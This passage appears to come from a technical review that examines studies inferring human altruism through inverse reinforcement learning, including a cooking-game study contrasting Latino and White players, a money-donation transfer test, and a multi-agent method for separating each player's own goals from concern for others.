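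The four agents rank as one would expect if the algorithm had picked up the difference between the groups. According to the University of Washington, the agent trained on Latino players also gave away more onions than the one trained on White players. The published evidence from the original kitchen is mainly the ratio, which measures the agents' rewards. Oliveira and colleagues also illustrate the agents' behaviour with one path for each, in which the "Latino" agent shares and the "White" agent cooks.

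### Which features differed

Researchers can examine a learned reward function to see what it rewards. Both groups' functions put a high value on having onions in the pot, which is the obvious goal of the game. Compared with the function learned from White players, the one learned from Latino players put a higher value on an onion being on the bridge and on the other chef having an onion. On a scale where onions in one's own pot are worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino players' function and 0.08 in the White players' function.

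The values 0.27 and 0.08 can't safely be treated as altruism weights, because each is scaled by how much the group values onions in its own pot. Suppose both groups value an onion in the other chef's hands at 0.8, but White players value onions in their own pot at 10 and Latino players value them at 3. Scaling then gives 0.08 for White players and 0.27 for Latino players, even though the groups care equally about the other chef and differ only in how much they want to make soup. Players on flat pay could easily differ in this way. Villin and Dimitrakakis use simulated players to try to estimate these two quantities separately.

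Another problem is that each trace ends when the player puts the onion down, before the other chef can pick it up. During a trace, the other chef can hold an onion only if it fetched one itself or received one earlier. If Latino players shared more, the other chef would have had an onion more often during those players' later trips. Because the algorithm compares visits to states, it could then assign a higher reward to the other chef having an onion, even if no player cared about that.

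The feature for an onion on the bridge rewards the agent even if nobody collects the onion. The feature for the other chef having an onion comes closer to measuring welfare, but none of the 18 inputs records whether the other chef delivered any soup.

Several other possible reasons for sharing depend on information that the network did not receive:

| Reason for sharing | What the network would need to know |
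|---|---|
| The other chef will deliver more soup | The other chef's score or the contents of its pot |
| The player dislikes being ahead | Both scores |
| The other chef has just asked | Whether the exclamation mark is showing |
| The player has no use for the onion | Time remaining and whether her own pot is full |

### When an onion costs little

Sharing took time and used an onion that could have become a third of a 10-point soup, so a player who shared usually gave up about 3 points. Sharing is not altruistic in the sense used here when the player gives up nothing. This happened in the last few seconds of a round, when there was no time to turn an onion into soup, and when a player's pot already held three onions, so they had no immediate use for a fourth. The network could not detect these moments, because its input for the pot showed only whether it contained onions.

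Pay was flat, so players who gave up points lost no money. In *Economic Games on the Internet*, Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) tested whether money changes how people play, using 756 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, one of the platforms that Oliveira and colleagues later used. Dictators gave away 43.8 per cent on average when the game did not affect their pay, and 33.2 per cent when up to a dollar was at stake. Money made no significant difference to contributions in a public goods game or to transfers in a trust game. The first round in the kitchen most resembles a dictator game, because only one player can help the other, so flat pay may well have increased sharing.

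There is also evidence that people are more generous when it costs them less. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, studied 641 people playing prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does. People cooperated more when less money was at stake. However, each person played at several different stakes, and so could choose to be generous where it cost least. The kitchen players did not have a range of stakes to compare, so the effect may have been weaker for them.

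Sharing that requires little sacrifice could exaggerate a difference between the groups, though it would not produce one by itself. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest paying players for each soup. Latino players should still share more when it costs them money if they cared more about the other chef, but the gap might narrow if they were simply less interested in their scores.

The calls for help are harder to account for. Every player's partner made them in round 1, so data from that round can't show how much people would have shared without being asked. The groups might also differ in how readily they respond to requests, or in how rude they think it is to ignore one. Turning off the exclamation mark for a random half of the players would have been an easy way to test this.

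### Who was in each group

The two groups differed in more than cultural background:

| | White players | Latino players |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 190 | 110 |
| Women | 77.9% | 51.8% |
| Men | 22.1% | 48.2% |
| Average age | 30.8 | 30.1 |
| Politically left | 42.6% | 54.6% |
| Politically centrist | 41.1% | 20.9% |
| Politically right | 16.3% | 24.5% |

The imbalance in gender matters because men shared more than women in round 1. In a supplement to the 2025 paper, Oliveira and colleagues put the difference at about 10 per cent after controlling for age and politics, and describe it as twice the difference between the cultural groups. It isn't clear what these figures mean. If men shared 0.10 more onions per soup than women, the larger proportion of men among Latino players would account for about 0.03 of the 0.10 gap between the groups. If men shared 0.20 more, twice that gap, the imbalance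 would account for about 0.05, or half.

Oliveira and colleagues report that Latino players shared significantly more even after the analysis adjusted for gender. But the agents learned from all of each group's traces without this adjustment. The two agents may therefore differ partly because about half of the people in the "Latino" agent's training data were men, compared with fewer than a quarter for the "White" agent.

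Men shared more in the cooking game, which is another reason to doubt that it measures altruism in general. In *Gender differences in dictator giving*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) studied 1,161 people playing a dictator game for real money, and found that women gave away 35 per cent of their money on average while men gave 25 per cent. They also cite an earlier study in which women gave more than men only when giving was expensive. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* reports no gender difference in dictator games, but reports that men gave more in "generosity games", in which giving does not reduce the giver's own payoff. The cooking game is similar because players received flat pay. Men may therefore have shared more because sharing did not reduce their pay, and if the researchers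 had paid for each soup, women might have shared more.

The effect of political views was less clear. Among players who received help in round 2, those on the left shared more in round 3 than centrists did, but there was no such pattern among players who received no help. Oliveira and colleagues calculate that they would need 205 people in each political group to rule out having missed other effects, and they had only 58 on the right. The agents learned only from round 1, so this result does not directly affect their rewards, but it suggests that people differ in how they respond to help as well as in how much they share at the start.

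### One reward for a whole group

In the 2023 version of the study, Oliveira and colleagues report that gender, age, race and political views together account for only 8 per cent of the variation in sharing. Knowing that someone is Latino is therefore little help in predicting how many onions she will give away. An agent that assumed she would share as much as the average member of her group would often be wrong.

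The training method also discards information about individuals. Suppose every player in one group shares 16 per cent of their onions, while in another group 16 per cent of players share all their onions and the rest share none. If all players carry the same number of onions along the same paths, the two groups visit each state equally often. The algorithm would then learn the same reward from both, and the resulting agent might share an onion occasionally, which hardly anyone in the second group does. Gal and colleagues' method of sorting responses into types could help if it kept each player's traces together.

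Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two groups and one kind of altruistic act, in a simple game where the generous choice was obvious, and that they chose the features by hand. They cite an earlier experiment in which Maasai men in East Africa played the trust game differently when the researchers presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, so one game may be a poor guide to a group's values. They tested the learned rewards in new kitchens and a donation problem, but not on new people from the two groups. They also warn that agents that learn from a community could acquire its prejudices, and that someone could use an agent's imitation of a person's culture to win that person's trust.

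## Does the learned reward carry over to new situations?

The main reason to learn a reward function instead of copying people's moves is that it can guide an agent in situations nobody has demonstrated. Oliveira and colleagues tested this twice, first by moving their agents to new kitchens and then by giving them a problem about money that didn't involve a kitchen.

### Six new kitchens

Oliveira and colleagues made six new layouts by moving the player's starting position, the onion store and the counters. In three of them, sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking it. In two it took more, and in one it took about the same number. They then calculated each agent's sharing ratio in the new layouts, using the reward functions from the original kitchen without further training.

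The agent trained on Latino players had a higher ratio than the one trained on White players in all six kitchens. Both agents had relatively high ratios in the three kitchens where sharing took fewer steps, as one would expect if they weighed the value of helping against the effort.

But the ratio can also fall because a path is longer. In the earlier example, adding two steps worth 0.2 each to the four-step sharing path lowers the ratio from 0.6 to 0.53, although the path's total reward rises from 1.2 to 1.6. An agent that accumulates reward could therefore favor sharing more even though the ratio is lower. Measuring how generous the agents were in each kitchen would require counting the onions they shared.

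It is also unclear which part of the reward carried over. Ten of the network's 18 inputs depend on where the player is standing. In a new layout, an agent encounters combinations of positions that were rare or absent in training, so the rewards there are extrapolated. The ranking still held, which is mildly encouraging. However, the researchers trained only one reward function for each group, so all six results compare the same two networks. They also did not compare the agents with people playing in the new kitchens.

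### The keep-or-donate problem

In the second test, both agents are programs, and one decides at each step whether to donate 1 unit of money to the other, poorer agent. The donor starts with 5 units and the other agent with 2, and an episode lasts 100 steps. At each step, each agent has expenses of 1 unit with probability 0.8 or 2 units with probability 0.2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the donor receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the other agent receives 2.

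The poorer agent can't get by on this, because its expenses average 1.2 units a step and its salary is only about 0.25. The donor earns about 1.25 units a step, barely more than its own expenses, so it can't support both agents for long.

Oliveira and colleagues generalized two features from the kitchen. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". Each feature is 1 if the agent's balance is above zero and 0 otherwise. The donor also loses 1 whenever its own balance reaches zero.

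| Donor | Weight on "other agent has the resource" | Weight on "I have the resource" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | 1 |
| Trained on White players | 0.08 | 1 |
| Trained on Latino players | 0.27 | 1 |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 1 |

The agents learned through Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each state s, which here is a pair of balances. They trained for 100,000 episodes, choosing at random at first and gradually favouring the action with the higher estimated value.

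### One decision

Suppose the other agent has 1 unit left, no salary is due, and a gift arrives before expenses. The other agent will run out without the gift. The gift raises its balance to 2 units, which keeps it above zero if its expenses are 1 (probability 0.8). The gift is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.216 to the Latino-trained donor and 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 to the White-trained one.

Running out costs the donor 2, because it loses the reward of 1 for having money and pays the penalty of 1. Looking only at this step, giving pays if it raises the donor's risk of running out by less than 10.8 percentage points for the Latino-trained donor, or 3.2 points for the White-trained one. The actual increase depends on the donor's balance:

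| Donor's balance | Risk of running out if it keeps | Risk if it gives | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 2 | 20% | 100% | 80 points |
| 3 | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| 4 or more | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

No increase falls between 3.2 and 10.8 points, so the two donors make the same choice at every balance. Both give when they have at least 4 units and keep when they have 2 or 3. They give away their last unit because they will run out either way. The fully altruistic donor, whose limit is 40 points, also gives when it has 3.

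The two trained donors differ only when they look further ahead. Suppose a donor has 6 units, will receive no salary for three steps, and is considering a single gift. If it keeps its money, it runs out only if its expenses are 2 at all three steps, which has a probability of 0.8 per cent. If it gives, it runs out if its expenses are 2 at two or more steps, which has a probability of 10.4 per cent. Giving therefore raises the risk by 9.6 points, so if later rewards are not discounted, the Latino-trained donor gives and the White-trained donor keeps its money.

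These calculations assume that the gift comes before expenses and that rewards depend on balances at the end of each step. Oliveira and colleagues put salaries after expenses but do not state in words when the gift arrives. If it arrives after expenses, and balances cannot fall below zero, it always leaves the other agent with 1 unit. The limits then rise to 13.5 and 4 points, but the choices above stay the same.

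Whether a gift comes before or after expenses matters more when the other agent has nothing. Expenses would immediately use up a gift that came before them, but the agent would still have 1 unit if the gift came afterward. In the researchers' example episodes, donors tended to give more when the other agent's balance was depleted. If "depleted" means zero, this fits a gift that comes after expenses.

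### A result that the weights almost guarantee

Over 100 episodes, the Latino-trained donor gave more often than the White-trained one. Oliveira and colleagues report in a supplement that this also held when episodes lasted 200 steps and when the probability of the higher expense was 0.1 or 0.3 instead of 0.2.

It is unsurprising that donors with a higher weight on the other agent gave more. Each donor looks for the policy with the highest A + wB, where A is the reward from its own balance, B is how long the other agent has money, and w is the weight on the other agent. Suppose raising w made a donor switch to a policy with a lower B. That policy would need a higher A to make up for the loss, and since B counted for less at the old weight, the donor would already have preferred it. So if a donor finds its best policy at each weight, raising the weight never leaves the other agent without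 money for longer, on average. The number of gifts could in principle behave differently, but giving is the donor's only way to raise B. The experiment confirms that the agents learned to act on the weights they received, but it offers little evidence that the weights describe people.

### From onions to money

The two trained donors differ only in one number, which is 0.08 for one and 0.27 for the other. This gap might reflect how much each group wanted to make soup rather than how much it cared about the other chef (see the previous section). If so, the Latino-trained agent is more generous with money partly because the people it learned from were less interested in making soup.

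Oliveira and colleagues linked onions to money by hand, and they acknowledge that features chosen this way can introduce bias. Another designer might have used the network's input for whether the player was holding an onion, which looks closer to having money than onions in a pot do. If both groups valued holding an onion half as much as having onions in the pot, dividing by that value instead would double the weights to 0.16 and 0.54.

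With yes-or-no features, the donor also gets the same reward whether the other agent has 1 unit or 50, so its only reason to give more than 1 unit is to delay the next shortage. Someone who cared about the other agent's welfare would presumably want it to have more than the minimum.

An altruism weight estimated from one resource might be wrong for another, even within the same community. Archambault, Kalenscher and De Laat (2019) had Maasai herders in Kenya play dictator games with various resources, including six kinds of goods, and found that sharing depended on both the resource and how close the recipient was to the giver.

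No people played the donation game, so its main prediction, that Latino participants would donate more than White participants, is untested. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing it with people and say that a mismatch would mean the AI was culturally misaligned. Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington that he expected the approach to scale with more, and more varied, data from each culture. Variety seems more important than amount, because more rounds in the same kitchen would not show whether people are as generous with money as they are with onions.

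### The same game with one more sentence

Even with the same resource and payoffs, people may behave differently if they understand the situation differently. *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (Cronk, 2007) describes 50 trust games that the anthropologist Lee Cronk ran with Maasai men in Kenya in 2005. Each player started with 100 shillings, about a day's wage, and Cronk tripled whatever the first player sent. Half of the pairs heard one extra sentence, "This is an osotua game."

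*Osotua* literally means "umbilical cord". It refers to a lasting relationship in which people ask each other for help, but only for what they need. They give freely, but no more than is needed. A gift does not create a debt, and over many years help may go almost entirely in one direction.

| Average | No extra sentence | "This is an osotua game" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money that first players sent | 38.0% | 30.8% |
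| Amount that first players expected back | 90 shillings | 64 shillings |
| Share of money that second players returned | 32.5% | 25.5% |

People gave less when the game was called osotua, after a tradition of generosity. The difference was only just significant when Cronk combined both players' gifts, and the drop in first players' gifts alone could have been chance. In the osotua games, second players returned a larger share to those who had sent less, perhaps because a man who kept more of his money seemed to need it more. Cronk found no significant relationship between the amount sent and the share returned in the ordinary games.

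A reward function based on payoffs would predict the same behaviour in both versions. If it were fitted to the ordinary games, it would overestimate how much the same men gave in the osotua games, and fitting it to the osotua games would produce the opposite error. To predict behaviour in both, the agent would need to know which kind of relationship the players thought they were in.

Gerkey's *Cooperation in context* (2013) found a similar effect in Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, where collectives organise fishing and herding. Describing a public goods game in terms of these collectives changed the relationship between what people contributed and what they expected. Anyone applying the kitchen agent's weight to a real decision would face the same difficulty, since a donation might look like charity, a loan or a family duty.

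### Learning what a value means

One alternative to linking features by hand is to let people show what a value means in each setting. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the problem in two. Their method first learns a grounding, which is a rule that scores how well each action serves a value in a particular setting. It then learns how much weight each agent gives to each value:

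reward = w₁ × score on value 1 + w₂ × score on value 2 + …

The method learns the grounding from comparisons between pairs of action sequences, each with a number for how much better one sequence serves the value than the other. It learns the weights with the same kind of IRL as the cooking study, but keeps the scores fixed.

People could compare rounds of the kitchen game by how well the other chef did, and donation episodes by how well the other person did. The weight on the other's welfare could then carry over from one to the other without anyone deciding that an onion corresponds to a unit of money. This would take many comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used 10,000 in one simulated problem and 7,000 in another.

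The weight would also depend on the scale of the scores. In their example, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the highway. If time were measured in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double. With the same weights, the totals would then be −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the highway, so the driver would take the city route. Likewise, before applying an altruism weight for onions to money, a designer would have to decide how much money is comparable to an onion.

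Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method only on simulated agents. In a firefighting problem, agents balanced professional practice against saving lives at all costs, and the method recovered the weights they gave these two values to within about 0.002. The test was favourable because the algorithm had each agent's exact policy instead of a limited sample of its behaviour.

In a second problem, based on part of Shanghai's road network, the method predicted routes perfectly but sometimes got the weights wrong. For one simulated driver, the true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the method estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Fast roads in this network also saved fuel, so drivers who cared about the environment and drivers who cared about time took the same routes. The error would matter in a city where the fastest roads used more fuel. The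 calls for help in the cooking game cause the same problem.

A related method groups people by their preferences instead of their background. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) learned one shared grounding for simulated agents and sorted them into groups with similar weights. In a firefighting problem, 15 agents had five different sets of weights, and the method found four or five groups, whose weights predicted about 97 per cent of the agents' preferences. In a driving problem, 28 agents had 14 sets of weights. The method found only four to six groups and predicted 91 per cent of preferences, but its scores for comfort agreed with the agents' own judgements only 75 per cent of the time.

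In the cooking game, such a method could group a generous White player with a generous Latino player, which might describe both better than their ethnic groups' averages do. It could not represent spite, because it gives every value a positive weight. Neither 2026 paper tests whether weights learned in one setting predict behaviour in another, which is the most important test here.

Both methods also assume that people largely agree on what each value means in a given setting. In Cronk's games, generosity may have meant sending a good share of one's money in the ordinary version and giving only what the other man needed in the osotua version. A grounding learned from the ordinary games would then score the osotua players as less generous, even though they may have had a different idea of what generosity requires.

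## Separating a player's altruism from its own goals

The weights of 0.08 and 0.27 from the cooking game may reflect how much people wanted to make soup as well as how much they cared about the other chef. Villin and Dimitrakakis propose estimating the two separately by watching the same players with different partners. They worked out when this should succeed and tested it on simulated players rather than people, comparing the estimates with the goals and altruism weights they had set.

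### Changing the partner

Suppose chef A can pass an onion to chef B or keep it, and she passes it 73 per cent of the time. Under the noisy-choice rule with σ = 1, passing is worth 1 more to her than keeping. She may simply like passing onions. Or passing may lower her own reward by 1, but she cares about B as much as about herself, and B gains 2 from the onion.

Now chef C, who has no use for onions, replaces B. If A likes passing, she will still pass 73 per cent of the time. If she was passing for B's sake, only the penalty of 1 remains, and she will pass 27 per cent of the time.

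This test works only if the observer knows what B and C want. If B gained 4 from an onion, the same choices would imply that A cared about B only half as much as about herself. The observer has to learn B's goals from B's choices, but those choices may also reflect concern for A. The observer therefore has to estimate everyone's goals and altruism weights together.

Villin and Dimitrakakis write the reward of player i in a group of n players as

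reward of i = rᵢ + wᵢ × (average r of the other n − 1 players).

Here rᵢ is the player's intrinsic reward, or what it wants for itself, and wᵢ is its altruism weight. If A's intrinsic reward is 4, her two partners' are 2 and 6 (an average of 4), and her weight is 0.5, her total reward is 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. Any pleasure she takes in passing onions, known as warm glow, is part of rᵢ and so counts as one of her own goals in this model.

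The weight applies to the partners' average reward, so each partner counts for less in a larger group. With a weight of 1, A values a single partner as much as herself, but each of three partners only a third as much. If everyone's weight is −1, the rewards always sum to zero, and the players are pure rivals. If everyone's weight is n − 1, the number of partners each player has, they all pursue the group's total.

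A player's intrinsic reward depends only on the situation and that player's own action. Player A can therefore affect player B's reward only by changing what happens next. When A passes B an onion, B earns nothing at that moment but can make soup later. If the game ended with A's choice, her altruism weight would not affect that choice. To model a dictator game this way, an observer would have to add a later step in which the recipient enjoys the money.

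### Quantal response equilibrium

When several players act at once, the value of an action depends on the others' actions, so the noisy-choice rule needs an assumption about what each player expects the others to do. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player follows the noisy-choice rule and correctly predicts how often the others will take each action. As the noise shrinks to zero, a QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own policy.

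Suppose two chefs, A and B, meet in a corridor. Each can keep left or keep right, and each gains 3 if they make the same choice, because they don't collide. If A expects B to keep left 93 per cent of the time, keeping left is worth 2.79 to her and keeping right 0.21. With σ = 1, she then keeps left 93 per cent of the time. If B expects this of A, B also keeps left 93 per cent of the time, and both expectations are correct.

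The same corridor has two other equilibria. Both chefs could keep left only 7 per cent of the time, or both could choose at random. Villin and Dimitrakakis nevertheless state that a reward function has only one QRE. They cite Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, who proved this for networks of competitive games in which the players' weighted payoffs sum to zero. The result does not extend to games in which players gain by coordinating, as chefs in a shared kitchen often do. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) describes how the equilibria of simple coordination games split into separate branches.

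This mistake does little harm to the identifiability results. They concern which rewards would make observed play a QRE, so it doesn't matter if those rewards also allow other equilibria. The mistake matters more for a method that predicts play from rewards, because that method may compute an equilibrium the players never reached.

### What one group leaves open

Suppose the observer somehow knows everyone's altruism weight and has seen unlimited play by one group. The intrinsic rewards are still ambiguous, because extra terms can cancel over a run of play, as they do for a single player. For any assignment of numbers φ to states, the rewards

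rᵢ(s, a) + γ × (expected φ of the next state) − φ(s)

lead to the same play as rᵢ(s, a), where γ is the discount factor.

A second group helps because A's partners are part of her environment. If she leaves an onion on the counter, B cooks it and C ignores it, so the same action leads to different next states. Extra terms that cancel when A works with B usually don't cancel when she works with C. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had turned the known result for a single player in two environments into an easily checked condition. Villin and Dimitrakakis get the two environments by changing the player's partners.

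An error in A's rewards can stay hidden in both groups only if some φ accounts for it in the first group and some φ′ accounts for the same error in the second:

φ(s) − γ × E₁[φ(next state)] = φ′(s) − γ × E₂[φ′(next state)] for every state s and action a.

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next states that each group produces. These equations form a matrix with one row for each pair of state and action and two columns for each state. The rank condition requires this matrix to have rank 2|S| − 1, one less than its number of columns, where |S| is the number of states. The only remaining solutions are those in which φ and φ′ equal the same constant in every state. In a game with 512 states and five actions, the matrix has 2,560 rows and 1,024 columns, so its rank must be 1,023. If B and C behaved identically, the two halves of the matrix would match and its rank could not exceed 512.

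For a selfish player, meeting this condition in two groups is enough to determine the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. If A cares about her partners, the observer also needs to see the partners in two suitable groups. Otherwise, the observer could add something to A's reward for a certain state and subtract it from theirs without changing what A should do.

### Why the altruism weights can be recovered

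The main theorem covers the case where the altruism weights are also unknown. If there are n + 1 players for an n-player game, and the observer sees each of them in two groups that meet the rank condition, then their play determines every altruism weight exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. Three groups can be enough. For a two-player game, these are A with B, B with C, and A with C.

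The argument uses the logarithm of the noisy-choice rule. For player i in a QRE,

σ × log(probability of a in s) = rᵢ(s, a) + wᵢ × r̄(s) + γ × E[V(next state)] − V(s).

Here r̄(s) is the other players' average expected reward in state s, and V(s) is the total value that i expects from s onwards. If the observer knows σ, observed play gives the left-hand side. Suppose the observer then takes A's weight to be 0.5 when it is really 1. The term wᵢ × r̄(s) is now wrong, and some other quantity has to make up the difference:

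- The state values V cannot do it. The rank condition lets them shift only by a constant, while the error varies from state to state with the other players' rewards.
- A's intrinsic rewards cannot do it, because they have to be the same in every group. In the example, passing would have to cost her nothing when she works with B and 1 when she works with C.
- B's intrinsic rewards cannot do it. They would have to double, making an onion worth 4 to B instead of 2. But a chef who gained 4 from an onion would choose it over nothing 98 per cent of the time, and B does so only 88 per cent of the time.

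The published proof rules out these adjustments one at a time, but at least one combination of them leaves play unchanged. If every player's weight is −1, the observer can add any amount to everyone's intrinsic reward in a particular state. Each player gains that amount and loses the same amount through disliking the others' gains, so nobody plays differently in any group. The observer therefore cannot determine the intrinsic rewards even up to a constant. Weights of exactly −1 are unlikely, but the problem shrinks only gradually as the weights move away from −1. With weights of −0.9, a reward that everyone shares affects play at a tenth of its true size, and an observer with limited data could easily miss it.

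The theorem also assumes that all players are equally noisy and that the observer knows how noisy they are. As with a single player, the observer can infer only the ratio of rewards to noise from play. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) gets around this in two-player zero-sum games by fixing the overall size of the rewards in advance.

If everyone's noise doubles, the estimate of A's altruism weight stays the same, because the rewards inferred for A and B double too. But the estimate is wrong if only B is noisier than the observer thinks. For example, if B chooses an onion over nothing 88 per cent of the time, the inferred gain to B is 2 when B's σ is 1 and 4 when it is 2. A's weight is then 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. An observer who assumes equal noise is in effect assuming how the strengths of different people's wants compare, and play alone cannot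 confirm that assumption.

### Partners who are too much alike

The rank condition is a yes-or-no test that assumes the observer knows exactly how players behave. With limited data, two groups can pass it and still be nearly useless. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states and an expert who wants to be in the second one. The expert's actions have no effect on where it goes in one environment and hardly any in another. Although the two environments satisfy the rank condition, a reward that penalises the second state fits the expert's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the other. In a new environment where actions matter, an agent with this reward avoids the state the expert wanted.

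Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much two environments differ, not only whether they differ. For the chefs, this means B and C must behave quite differently in the situations where A's motives matter. Rolland and colleagues add that small errors in estimating the transitions can change the rank, so partners who behave identically may appear to pass the test. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice and that an observer often can't choose who works with whom. They advise collecting play from several groups and estimating how uncertain the answer remains.

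Some ambiguity remains no matter how many groups are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the situation changes by itself, such as the weather or customer demand, observing more experts can never determine the reward up to a constant. A countdown clock in a cooking game is one example. An observer could add a reward for having 30 seconds left without changing how anyone plays. This error is harmless as long as nobody can control the clock.

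### Two ways to estimate goals and altruism

Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two Bayesian methods for estimating intrinsic rewards and altruism weights from a limited record of play. Both start with a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each possible answer, and update it with the data. The prior treats all altruism weights between −5 and 5 as equally plausible and keeps intrinsic rewards between 0 and 1. Both methods search by repeatedly adjusting a candidate set of rewards to fit the data better and adding random noise. The candidates they pass through show the range of plausible answers.

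The direct method takes a candidate set of rewards, computes a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) for each group, and calculates how probable the recorded actions would be if the players followed that equilibrium. This is slow because every change to the rewards requires computing a new equilibrium for each group. The method also relies on the computed equilibrium being the one the players were in.

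The policy-oriented method avoids computing equilibria by working in two steps. It first estimates, from the recorded actions alone, a range of policies that each group might be following. It then judges candidate rewards by how close those policies come to an equilibrium:

plausibility of the rewards ∝ prior × exp(−c × gap).

The number c sets how strictly the method expects players to be near equilibrium. The main version uses the policy stability gap, which the method calculates as follows:

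1. Take one player and hold the other players' estimated policies fixed.
2. Use the candidate rewards to calculate what the noisy-choice rule would have this player do in each state.
3. Measure how far the player's estimated policy is from that prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ.
4. Add up the divergences over all states, and repeat for every player.
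5. Take the largest total as the gap.

In the example, A passes onions to C 27 per cent of the time, but the theory that she likes passing predicts 73 per cent. For that one state, the divergence is 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.73) + 0.73 × ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.46. With c = 5, the theory is about a tenth as plausible as one that predicts 27 per cent, since exp(−5 × 0.46) is about 0.1.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also tried a gap based on how much a player could gain by switching to its best policy. This takes more computation because the method has to find that policy first.

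Villin and Dimitrakakis present the policy-oriented method as not assuming that players are in a QRE. It tolerates departures from one, but rewards still score best when they make the observed play a QRE. If people depart from equilibrium in a consistent direction, the method will adjust its estimates of their goals or altruism to explain it. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether either gap captures human irrationality.

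### Results on random games

The main test used ten randomly generated three-player games, each with 512 states and five actions. The players in each game were drawn from a pool of four simulated players, which gave four possible groups of three. Each simulated player had random altruism weights and an intrinsic reward of 1 for some randomly chosen state-action pairs and 0 for the rest. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or split equally among the four.

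The table gives the average squared error in the altruism weights, on a scale where 1 is the error expected from random guessing. The last two are existing methods that Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted to the altruism model but not to data from several groups.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-oriented, gain from best policy | 0.392 | 1.431 |
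| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Multi-agent marginal Q-learning (MAMQL) | – | 0.855 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | – | 3.313 |

With the best method, using four groups instead of one cut the error in altruism about 15-fold and the error in intrinsic rewards about sevenfold. The amount of data was the same, so the improvement came from the variety of groups.

The direct method did almost as well with one group as with four, which is puzzling. One possible reason is that it was given the range of intrinsic rewards, 0 to 1. Where a player's true rewards in a state are 0 for one action and 1 for another, many of the alternatives that would normally fit equally well fall outside this range. An observer of real people would have no such limits. The direct method was also less dependable in four-player games, where it got worse with more data. It took 6,200 seconds per random game on average, compared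 with 384 for the best method.

An error of 0.024 is small compared with random guessing but not compared with human altruism. It corresponds to a typical error of 0.45 to 0.65 in a weight that can range from −5 to 5, depending on how one defines random guessing. The students in Witzig's dictator experiment had weights of around 0.5, so an error of this size could make a generous student look selfish. The one-group error of 0.352 corresponds to a typical error of 1.7 to 2.4 in the weight.

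It is hard to tell how noisy the simulated players were. Taken literally, the formulas in the paper imply a σ of 10 in these games, at which a player choosing between two actions would pick one worth 1 more only 52 per cent of the time. But Villin and Dimitrakakis say that a prior favouring small values of their noise parameter amounts to expecting confident behaviour, which makes sense only if σ was 0.1. In further tests, they found that inference became difficult when play was very random. It also became difficult when play was almost free of mistakes, because a player who never makes a mistake reveals which option she prefers but not by how much.

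In the same tests, the estimates depended on the prior. Both methods performed poorly when the prior over intrinsic rewards was too narrow or too wide, and with an almost flat prior the estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guesses. Estimates of altruism were more sensitive to such settings than estimates of intrinsic rewards. Researchers can check the settings against the true answer only when the players are simulated, because the true answer isn't known for people.

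### Three chefs who dislike one another

The second experiment tested whether an agent could learn to be altruistic by watching players who were not. Three simulated chefs worked in a small kitchen, two at a time. Chef 1 earned an intrinsic reward of 1 for delivering a soup, chef 3 for cooking one, and chef 2 for either. Their altruism weights were random numbers between −0.25 and 0, so each chef was indifferent or mildly spiteful toward its partners. They could help each other by passing ingredients or get in the way by blocking the pot.

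The methods received 1,000 recordings, either all of chefs 1 and 2 together or split among the three possible pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced chef 1 or chef 2 with an AI agent. In place of chef 1, for instance, the agent's reward was

estimated r of chef 1 + w × estimated r of chef 2,

with a w of the researchers' choosing, from −8 to 8. The remaining chef now pursued only its own intrinsic reward. The researchers compared how well it did with how well it would have done beside an agent that knew the true rewards.

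| Method | Altruism error | Intrinsic reward error | Error in the agent's policy | Error in how well the chef does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Policy-oriented, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
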